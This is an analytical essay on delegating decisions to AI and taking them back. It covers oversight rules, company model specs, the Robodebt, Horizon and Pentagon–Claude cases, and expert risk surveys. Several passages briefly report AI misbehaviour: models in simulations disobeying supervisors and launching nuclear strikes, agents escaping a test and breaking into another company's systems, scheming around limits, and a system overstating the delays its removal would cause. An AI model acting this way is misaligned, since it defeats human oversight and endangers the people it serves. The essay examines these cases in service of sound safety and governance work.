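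The accord had no dates until December. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

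These commitments concern what developers do with their models, so they don't limit what a hospital may hand over to AI. They could still help if the auditors interpreted safety broadly instead of looking only for deceptive models. An auditor might ask whether a developer knows how often its customers' staff catch planted errors, or whether its largest customers could work for a week without the product.

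### What companies ask of their own models

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and use some of them in training. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and should generally put this ahead of being helpful. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

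Microsoft's ranking would be useful to a hospital that caps its AI system's spending. A model that treats the cap as an obstacle might look for permitted ways to exceed it, while one that follows the draft code would report that it couldn't fill an order within the cap. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, according to THE Journal, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

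None of this would have prevented the hospital's mistake, because the system did what the board asked and would have accepted shutdown. OpenAI's emphasis on human agency might have helped more, since a model that followed it could have told the board in the second year that its younger nurses no longer triaged patients without the system. In its constitution, Anthropic expects to widen what AI systems may do on their own as trust grows, but thinks that giving them high-stakes power nobody can revoke calls for extreme caution. That describes the company's outlook and doesn't stop a customer from granting such power by accident.

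These documents also depend on training to work, and a misaligned model may be one that failed to learn them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes. Whoever sets a limit should therefore enforce it outside the model where possible, for example by giving the purchasing system a bank account that can't be overdrawn. Researchers who prioritize deception would be right to add that a scheming model might look for a hidden way around even that.

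The rules differ both in whether they bind anyone today and in whether they restrict an AI's authority or try to shape its intentions:

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Authority or intent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Binding | Particular uses, including deceptive techniques |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU; looser version in the UK | Authority |
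| US–China understanding on military AI | Spoken commitment | Authority |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the controls each company chooses |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | Company policy | Mostly intent |
| Microsoft's draft code | Draft | Both, through the model's training |

### Whether required oversight works

The laws in this table mostly rely on a person to watch the AI or approve its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they override one, they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm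 and then blame front-line staff for its errors.

Later work supports the first conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But combining them tended to help where the people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. In the Claude Code test, most users approved a planted command, which suggests that approval can also fail when the right answer is fairly plain.

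This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval but much weaker evidence against limits in general, because these experiments didn't test bans, spending caps or expiry dates, which don't need anyone to stay alert from case to case. Some overseers may also do the job well even though the average is poor. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then submit that justification to public review. The benefits office could meet the second requirement with a planted-error test, and a regulator could include such a test in the guidance for Article 14 before December 2027.

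### What a limit costs when the AI is better

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that shows how much diagnostic accuracy could be lost by limiting what AI may decide. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

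If the gap found with simulated patients held in practice, a ban on AI diagnosis would mean 470 fewer correct diagnoses in every 1,000 very hard cases. The real gap may be smaller, because simulated patients don't interrupt or forget their medicines, and a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists. But even if it were half as large, a ban would be hard to defend.

Requiring approval could also reduce the number of correct diagnoses. Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 of the system's diagnoses, 830 of them right, and rejects 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That makes 134 rejections. If the physician's own diagnosis is right in 36% of those cases, about 795 of the final diagnoses are right, 35 fewer than without review. A physician who rejected only the diagnoses that a second test contradicted might well improve on the system, so the effect of requiring approval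 depends on how good the review is.

The figures are a stronger argument against limiting AI in diagnosis than against limiting it elsewhere. A hospital can often find out whether a diagnosis was right. But accuracy in diagnosis doesn't settle how long a patient with three chronic illnesses should wait so that others can be seen sooner, because that depends partly on what the hospital is for. A hospital could let the AI diagnose everyone and still require the hospital's board to set the rules for who waits, with those rules expiring every six months. This would require some meetings but would reduce the number of correct diagnoses very little.

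### Limits as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to erode. They think some are worth trying, including rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets. But they argue that such measures usually sacrifice something valuable, and that the more a measure sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Companies may delegate decisions to AI regardless of "the spirit, or letter, of the law". A country that keeps its limits may fall behind one that doesn't, until the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence. The researchers call limits mostly stopgaps, though possibly important steps toward something sturdier.

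Recent European history fits this fairly well. The EU postponed Article 14 by 16 months before it had ever applied to anyone, and the UK loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. This doesn't prove that competition was responsible, since regulators were also waiting for unfinished technical standards, and a badly prepared rule might have done little good. Still, both changes gave companies more time or freedom to delegate decisions.

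A temporary limit may be enough for a single institution. A limit that lasts five years could let the hospital keep its clerks through the period when it would otherwise lose them, and give researchers time to improve detectors and outcome measures. The argument is much more troubling for a whole society, where the pressure to delegate decisions to AI may never ease.

International agreement is the most direct reply to the fear of falling behind. Fujimoto and Benz point to nuclear arms control, through which bitter rivals limited warheads and eliminated whole classes of missile. Much of it depended on verification. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, AI has no comparable form of verification because no accepted method can detect a harmful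 outcome before it happens. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Their objection is strongest for a treaty about what an AI intends. A treaty about what an AI has authority to decide might be easier to check. Inspectors could see whether launching a missile physically requires two people to turn keys, without understanding the AI that recommended the launch. Checking that a ministry's officials really decide its cases would be harder, since a government could restore an automated process the day after the inspectors left. Agreements can also lapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads did in February 2026.

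Liability can make careless delegation less profitable without a treaty. Suppose a company saves £2 million a year by dropping its checks, and this causes one extra accident every five years that costs other people £30 million. The expected harm is £6 million a year. If the company has to pay for all of it, dropping the checks loses £4 million a year. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the AI, the company expects to pay £1.5 million a year, and dropping the checks is profitable again. An EU directive adopted in 2024 extends liability for defective products to software sold from 9 December 2026, which should help people whom an AI product injures. It does much less for a society that is losing influence to AI, because nobody can sue over a lost skill or an ignored vote. Liability also has to fall on the institution, or managers will keep a nominal human approver to take the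 blame.

Insurance could turn a rare, uncertain bill into a cost that managers see every year. Insurers can compare customers and charge less to those with spending caps, tested reviewers and a working fallback. They may also refuse to cover AI, because thousands of hospitals using the same system could all suffer the same failure within a week. But an insurer that agreed to cover a hospital's losses during a shutdown would have a strong reason to check when the staff last ran the wards without the AI before setting the premium.

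## Cases in which institutions took decisions back from automated systems

Some institutions have had to take decisions back from automated systems without any rehearsal, and inquiries, courts and reporters have recorded what happened. The slowest of these reversals took more than a decade. The speed depended less on how advanced the system was than on who had the power to stop it and whether it needed a replacement.

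### Years of delay in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands

The three best-documented reversals involved systems simpler than advanced AI. One did simple arithmetic, another kept accounts, and the third used a fairly basic learning model to choose whom officials should investigate. The harm lasted so long partly because people hid things, which none of the systems could have done on purpose.

Australia's Robodebt scheme decided whether people on welfare had received too much money. Officials used to check doubtful cases by asking for payslips. From 2015 the government relied increasingly on a computer that took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student received benefits for half a year while she had no work, then earned A$26,000 in the other half. The computer would put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13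 in which she had truthfully reported none. The government would then claim that she owed it money unless she could find old payslips to disprove this.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging income didn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, counted the tribunal, the ombudsman and the lawyers involved among the checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". The government stopped the scheme only when a test case was heading for the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General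 had advised that the debts had no legal basis.

By then the scheme had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). The government refunded about A$750 million that people had already paid, cancelled the rest, and agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation in two settlements. The averaging was easy to switch off because nobody needed the debts, and the department could raise fewer of them while its staff went back to asking for evidence. Ministers and officials who had counted on the savings caused the delay, and some of them knew about the legal problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but officials left the warning out of the proposal that went to Cabinet.

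The British Post Office's system was much harder to remove. From 1999 it used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, to work out how much money each branch should hold. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make good any shortfall, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting when the software was at fault. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. More than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to the official inquiry's findings reported in the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

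The trade press published sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, but Parliament did not overturn most of the remaining convictions until 2024. Sub-postmasters had struggled to defend themselves because Fujitsu held the detailed records, and because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, was satisfied that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors.

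About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by July 2025, according to the Law Gazette, and payments had passed £1 billion. But branches still used Horizon that year because they couldn't open without a system to record sales, and the Post Office's replacement project was far behind schedule and over budget. The Post Office had stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft, but it still depended on the software to keep its accounts.

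The Dutch tax authority paid parents towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 a machine-learning model scored applications for risk, based partly on nationality, and officials investigated high-scoring applicants without knowing why they had scored high. The authority then demanded a whole year's benefit back for small mistakes. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might owe €10,000 or more.

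The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. One of the authority's own lawyers warned the same year that it had treated a group of parents wrongly, but parliament didn't see her memo until 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges, and the government resigned a month later. Compensation starts at €30,000 for each affected parent, and the total cost runs to billions of euros.

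These cases give some support to researchers who prioritise deception, because concealment prolonged all three. An AI system that tended to leave out awkward warnings when summarising legal advice for the Australian Cabinet would have done the same damage, and a detector might have caught that tendency. But much of the harm was visible for years. A clerk could have recalculated 200 randomly chosen Robodebts from payslips within weeks, and the tribunal's rulings already suggested what the clerk would find. Better information would probably have helped less than an independent body with the power to suspend the scheme.

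### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove Anthropic's Claude, a far more capable system, from its networks. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Staff used it to summarise intelligence and write software, and it was part of Maven, a Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and suggests airstrike targets. Claude could not fire a weapon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, said the department used it more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely.

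The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over its permitted uses, not because Claude had caused harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving those that relied on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

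Forecasts of how long the change would take varied widely. Swapping one model for another takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but each connection to other software needs separate work, and the replacement must pass security reviews. Before the ban, sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to wait three months or longer for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one government contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

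Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others stalled because they were still building automated workflows with Claude or because they expected the two sides to settle. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, where people had used Anthropic's programming tool to write many of the prompts and workflows.

The deadline also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Breaking Defense (2026) found that a March memo set the date at 2 September and an almost identical April memo set it at 29 September. CBS News reported that exemptions were available only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". In July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could disregard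 the order for now. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in computer networks. Senior NSA officials had argued that the work would be far more difficult without it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. A month earlier, officials had said that close to 100% of military systems had already been converted, so these figures are rough. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a reprint of a BBC report, says the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools by early October, just over seven months after the president's order. No published estimate covers the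 full cost.

The change was possible mainly because rival companies had models almost as good. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to supply the classified networks. By September some Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, according to Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department also kept a working system during the transition. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the removal, and the court found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The president had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful, a power that hospitals do not have over their suppliers.

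Legal uncertainty probably slowed the contractors down. The Air Force had warned contractors that its instructions could change again depending on the outcome in court. The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, though it left the department free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as open in November.

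The case is good evidence that a large institution can change AI suppliers within a year, even when many of its staff don't want to. It is much weaker evidence that people can take decisions back from AI, because another AI took over most of Claude's work. Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon needed several. Having several protects it if one supplier fails or falls behind, but not if all the models share a fault or if analysts forget how to sort intelligence without AI.

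Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury had no Anthropic models left a week after the president's order. The order came on a Friday, and the following Monday the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Knowing those dependencies before the president ordered the removal would have been more useful.

### Freeways and classrooms

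In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, according to Fortune.

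This decision was easy to take back because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, the police could see the problem for themselves, and passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver. But taking it back may not have made anyone safer. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The difference may well be larger or smaller on freeways, but if it is similar there, every trip that moves to a human driver adds some risk. The order would also have been far more disruptive in a state where most adults had never learned to drive.

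New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reported that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Students had been using AI to do their own schoolwork, and the districts could intervene quickly because teachers still knew how to set and mark assignments without it. It is hard to judge whether the restrictions will set students back, because studies of AI in schools have found both gains and losses in learning.

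A school district can block a chatbot on school computers, but it can't stop a student from using one at home. Such restrictions can also be easy to drop. New York banned ChatGPT from its school networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later.

### A skill the US Navy brought back

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary. No disaster forced the academy to reverse this decision, but it restored the subject in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

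A sextant gives a ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS gives it to within metres, so no captain would choose a sextant on an ordinary day. But a fallback only has to get the ship somewhere safe. The Navy could easily resume teaching the method because the academy that trains merchant officers had never stopped, and the government still published tables of the stars' positions every year. A few hours of classes won't make officers experts, and the evidence on deskilling suggests that they would need regular practice. But the Navy has kept people who can teach the method, so it could train more navigators if it had to.

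### What makes delegation reversible

The cases differ most in who could stop the system and what did the work afterwards:

| Decision or task | Who could stop the system | What did the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Ministers, under pressure from a court case | Staff asking for evidence, in fewer cases |
| Horizon's branch accounts | The Post Office | Horizon |
| Dutch benefit investigations | Ministers and the highest administrative court | Officials applying a less severe rule |
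| Claude at the Pentagon | The president and the defence secretary | Mostly other AI models |
| Waymo on freeways | California | Human drivers and slower routes |
| AI in schoolwork | School districts | Students and teachers |

Authority to stop a system is most useful when held by someone who doesn't profit from it. Robodebt's ministers could have ended the scheme at any time, but they would have lost the savings. California lost nothing by keeping Waymo off the freeways, and it could do so without first winning a court case.

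An institution most needs staff who can take over from an automated system when the decisions can't wait. An emergency department can't stop triaging patients for even an hour, whereas Australia could stop raising welfare debts for a month without hurting anyone. An institution that wants to save money on spare staff could therefore start by cutting those who cover decisions it can safely postpone.

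Someone other than the system and its supplier has to have access to the records. Robodebt covered income going back to the financial year 2010–11, and many people no longer had their payslips. In the imaginary hospital group, the AI renegotiates deliveries every hour, so if only the AI has the current timetable, a clerk who takes over won't know whether bandages are due to arrive.

The alternative to an automated system can be another machine, as at the Pentagon, or people using a slower method. Only the slower method returns the decision to people, and it also protects against a fault that every available AI shares. The Post Office had neither alternative, so it was still using Horizon long after a judge had described the bugs.

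A contract can require the supplier to keep the service running while the customer leaves, and to hand over the data in a form others can use. Customers have the most bargaining power before they sign. Once a hospital has let its roster clerks go, the supplier can charge more because it knows the hospital can't leave.

The hospital board already has the authority to switch its system off, but it is judged on throughput. It would do better to spend its money on clerks and records than on a more powerful off switch.

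However, these cases are a biased sample. Suppose that 100 institutions want to take a decision back from AI, and 30 succeed while 70 find it too expensive and give up. The 30 successes might lead to court rulings and news reports, while the 70 failures would leave very little record. Institutions that never noticed a problem would leave none. The success rate among known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often reversal is possible.

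None of the systems was more capable overall than the people overseeing it. Claude could outdo its users at many tasks, but it had no control over whether the Pentagon kept it. No system planned for its own removal or tried to talk its users out of removing it. The cases are evidence against the broadest form of the claim that shutting AI down is politically impossible, because governments have removed useful systems from particular jobs. They can't show whether a society could remove AI from most jobs at once, or at what point a loss of human influence would become permanent.

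### Exit plans for banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The bank must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Its contract must require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period.

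A similar rule for hospitals or benefits offices would deal with part of the competition problem. A hospital that is alone in paying for spare clerks has higher costs than its rivals, but if every hospital has to pay for them, none falls behind by being careful. Regulators could ask to see the plan, the contract and the results of the last test, without having to understand the AI or settle whether it was honest.

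The banking rule would need changes to protect human control. It covers only services from outside suppliers, so a hospital that built its own AI would not be covered. A plan to replace one AI with another would also satisfy it. For triage, a regulator could require at least one alternative in which people make the decisions, and ask how many trained people that would take.

Plans that work for one institution may fail when many need them at once. If 40 hospital groups list the same agency for emergency roster clerks, and the agency has 60 clerks, it can supply perhaps three or four of the groups. The Pentagon could turn to other companies because its dispute was with only one. If a model that most hospitals used had a fault, those hospitals would all turn to the same few alternatives in the same week.

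### Rehearsing work without the AI

Unlike a written plan, a rehearsal can show whether a nurse remembers how to triage a full waiting room, provided it lasts long enough. Suppose an emergency department receives 240 patients a day, and its staff can treat only 200 a day without the AI. After one eight-hour shift, about 13 extra patients are waiting, which looks manageable. After a week the backlog is 280, more than a day's arrivals. If extra nurses then raise the department's capacity to 250 a day, the backlog will take another four weeks to clear.

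To find this out without letting 280 patients pile up, the hospital can measure how many patients the staff treat per hour over two or three days, then calculate how long they could keep going. The test should include a night and a weekend, when fewer experienced people are on duty, and use the ordinary rota rather than volunteers.

Patients need protection during the test. The AI could continue to rank them in the background, with one senior doctor watching the rankings and stepping in if the nurses missed someone in danger. For purchasing, the staff should stock up on anything patients can't do without and then disconnect the AI completely, because if it kept placing orders in the background, it would hide the dependence the hospital wanted to find. The staff would soon learn whether suppliers still answered the phone, whether anyone could find the current prices, and who had the authority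 to sign.

The test also includes restarting the AI. Someone has to enter three days of handwritten decisions, and the system may make bad predictions if those records are incomplete. A hospital that finds the restart difficult will be tempted to skip the next rehearsal, so it is better to discover any problems while the test is small.

A rehearsal could also produce evidence about the AI's honesty. The board could ask the system beforehand how much longer patients will wait without it, then compare the forecast with the result. One wrong forecast would prove little. But if the system predicted six extra hours each time and the true figure was always about two, the board would know that the system overstated the delays its removal would cause. Researchers would then have a real case for testing whether the exaggeration was habitual or planned.

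## Expert surveys and the division of research effort

Most funders couldn't pay for everything that might have helped the imaginary hospital group, so they have to divide money and people's time among rehearsing shutdowns, building better lie detectors, following up patients and reading models' internal activity. The right split depends largely on how much of the danger comes from AI systems that hide something. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have asked experts, who disagree a great deal.

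### What a panel of 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. One risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control. Another, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers misaligned systems, including those that might use deception to seek power.

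The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

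On average, the experts gave AI pursuing its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and 9% with pragmatic efforts. Their estimate for loss of human agency with those efforts must have been between 5% and 10%, because no risk fell below 5% and only five others stayed above 10%. The estimates for the two risks with pragmatic efforts are therefore within about four points of each other, a small gap for guesses of this kind. For the five risks the panel considered most severe, the 95% confidence intervals on the business-as-usual estimates were 9 to 13 points wide.

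Those five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Neither misalignment nor loss of agency was in the top five for severity or among the five most common answers when every expert named up to three top concerns. But the categories overlap, so a funder can't simply split money by comparing the two percentages. Competitive dynamics would push a hospital to delegate more, and the panel's definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception. The hospital's scheduling system would fall under both misalignment and loss of agency, because it pursues a goal that patients wouldn't share and because people handed it their decisions.

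The panel's way of measuring harm probably also understated the severity of slow, open losses of control. Experts had to fit each risk into ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, property damage and loss of privacy. The list included harm to rights and democratic norms, but it had no separate category for an institution losing its ability to run itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to apply to security threats than to gradual social change, and a five-year horizon excludes most effects of a slow change. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' top concerns. The severity scale may have missed something that worried them, but the two rankings also came from different groups, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields.

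Some weaknesses affect the whole survey. Many of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, which is a reason to distrust the size of the estimates more than their ranking. Everyone also answered before 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, and the UK AI Security Institute found that monitoring was getting harder.

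The experts were not asked which remedies would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the results, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough where a risk comes from competition or from machines replacing human labour. This is the research team's own inference from the experts' comments, though a reasonable one. The large fall in the estimate for misalignment, from 17% to 9%, might mean that experts thought this risk relatively easy to reduce, or only that a higher estimate had more room to fall.

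### What safety researchers thought in 2020

An older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), addressed a question closer to the one a funder needs answered. It was sent to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of influence over the future, and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation.

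Two of the stories were the two parts of Christiano's "What failure looks like", one about systems that openly pursue easily measured goals and one about systems that seek influence and later turn on people. In the third, a single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world. The other two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

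These figures allow a very rough estimate of how much of the danger from misaligned AI depends on concealment. The share is about two thirds if the single hostile AI and the influence-seeking systems would both have to hide their aims, and the systems with measurable goals would not. It is about one third if a single AI could become so powerful so quickly that it had no need to hide. The wording of the questions makes the estimate less certain. Researchers were to count the story about measurable goals only where neither of the other two also happened, which would lower its share, but that story required people to lose only "some influence", which would raise it.

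The answers also varied widely around the medians. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every story received 70% or more from at least one researcher. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

The researchers answered the survey in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But Clarke and colleagues did observe that the scenario of a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the others, although researchers no longer thought it much more likely. About 69% of them had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since entering the field.

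### Counting papers, people and grants

To find out whether the mismatch persists, one could count the papers, people employed or grants on each topic, but every method leaves out something important. A count of AI safety papers would include the probes that failed to separate honesty from obedience, but it would probably miss the Polish colonoscopy study, which doctors wrote for other doctors, and the Australian inquiry into Robodebt. It would therefore omit some of the best evidence about losing control openly.

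A count of safety researchers would similarly leave out hospital auditors and bank regulators who do relevant work under other job titles, so a count of papers or people is likely to understate work on open loss of control. A count of grants is likely to understate work on deception, because it excludes what AI companies spend on their own research, and companies such as Google DeepMind and Goodfire do much of the work on reading models' internal activity.

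The Delphi panel's expertise counts can be misleading about how research effort is divided. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 127 in loss of human agency. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so these similar counts don't show an even split between the two. They describe what people felt able to judge, and someone who had once written a policy memo about autonomy counted as much as someone who had worked on it full-time for five years. Only nine panel members worked at leading AI companies.

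Few people seem to work on gradual disempowerment under that name. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major problems, names four organisations where someone might research it, one of them mainly a funder. In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, offered to comment on the first ten one-page research plans sent to him. He had received seven when he last updated the offer.

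### What to fund if nothing is hidden

Douglas made the offer at the end of a list of projects he would take on if he had much more time. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. One is to build indicators of human influence and work out how to act on them without people gaming the numbers. This was the project he most wished he could do himself, though he admitted he was making no effort to do it. Others include finding out why property rights have broken down in the past and studying earlier shifts of power, such as the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy or Norway's success in keeping oil money from making its government neglect its citizens. He also wanted simulations with hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether groups can escape arrangements that are bad for everyone.

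More ambitiously, Douglas hoped for a theory of how a whole civilisation could stay aligned with its members when it also shapes what they want. He expected this to be extremely difficult and guessed that people might have to wait for aligned AI to solve it. The indicators are therefore a stronger candidate for funding now, since even partial progress on them would help.

Ryan Greenblatt would spend the money differently, and he set out his alternatives in about an hour and a half in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The "intelligence curse" is the worry that powerful institutions will neglect people once they no longer need their labour. Greenblatt doubts that this would disempower everyone and thinks misalignment is more likely to do so, but he wanted to say what would help most if the worry were right.

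His main proposal is to require AI companies to give other organisations enough access to retrain their models and align them differently. A patients' association could then hire a specialist firm to retrain the hospital's scheduling system to give proper weight to people with long illnesses, and the hospital could choose that version. The original developer would still earn money from the model but would have less control over whom it served. Companies would need to keep some restrictions, for instance to stop anyone using a retrained model to make biological weapons.

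Greenblatt also wants everyone to have an AI representative that advises and acts for them, early enough to warn them before they lose power. He thinks this would mostly solve the problem. His other priority is public awareness, which companies could increase by releasing models more often and demonstrating what they can do. He puts less weight on open-source AI, redistributing wealth and Douglas's theory of civilisation, which he would leave to the representatives.

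One commenter on the proposals argued that AI representatives would be good enough to protect an ordinary person only once AI was also good enough to make that person powerless. Before then, a company's lawyers would use the same AI more effectively. Another asked what would happen if citizens had weak models while the government ran tens of thousands of much stronger ones. This seems a serious problem, because a strong AI might persuade a weaker one without telling it anything false. A third doubted that individuals needed access for retraining, since an assistant can learn about them from whatever information they give it. A fourth pointed out in the proposals' favour that powerful people are seldom united, and some would want to defend the system against the others.

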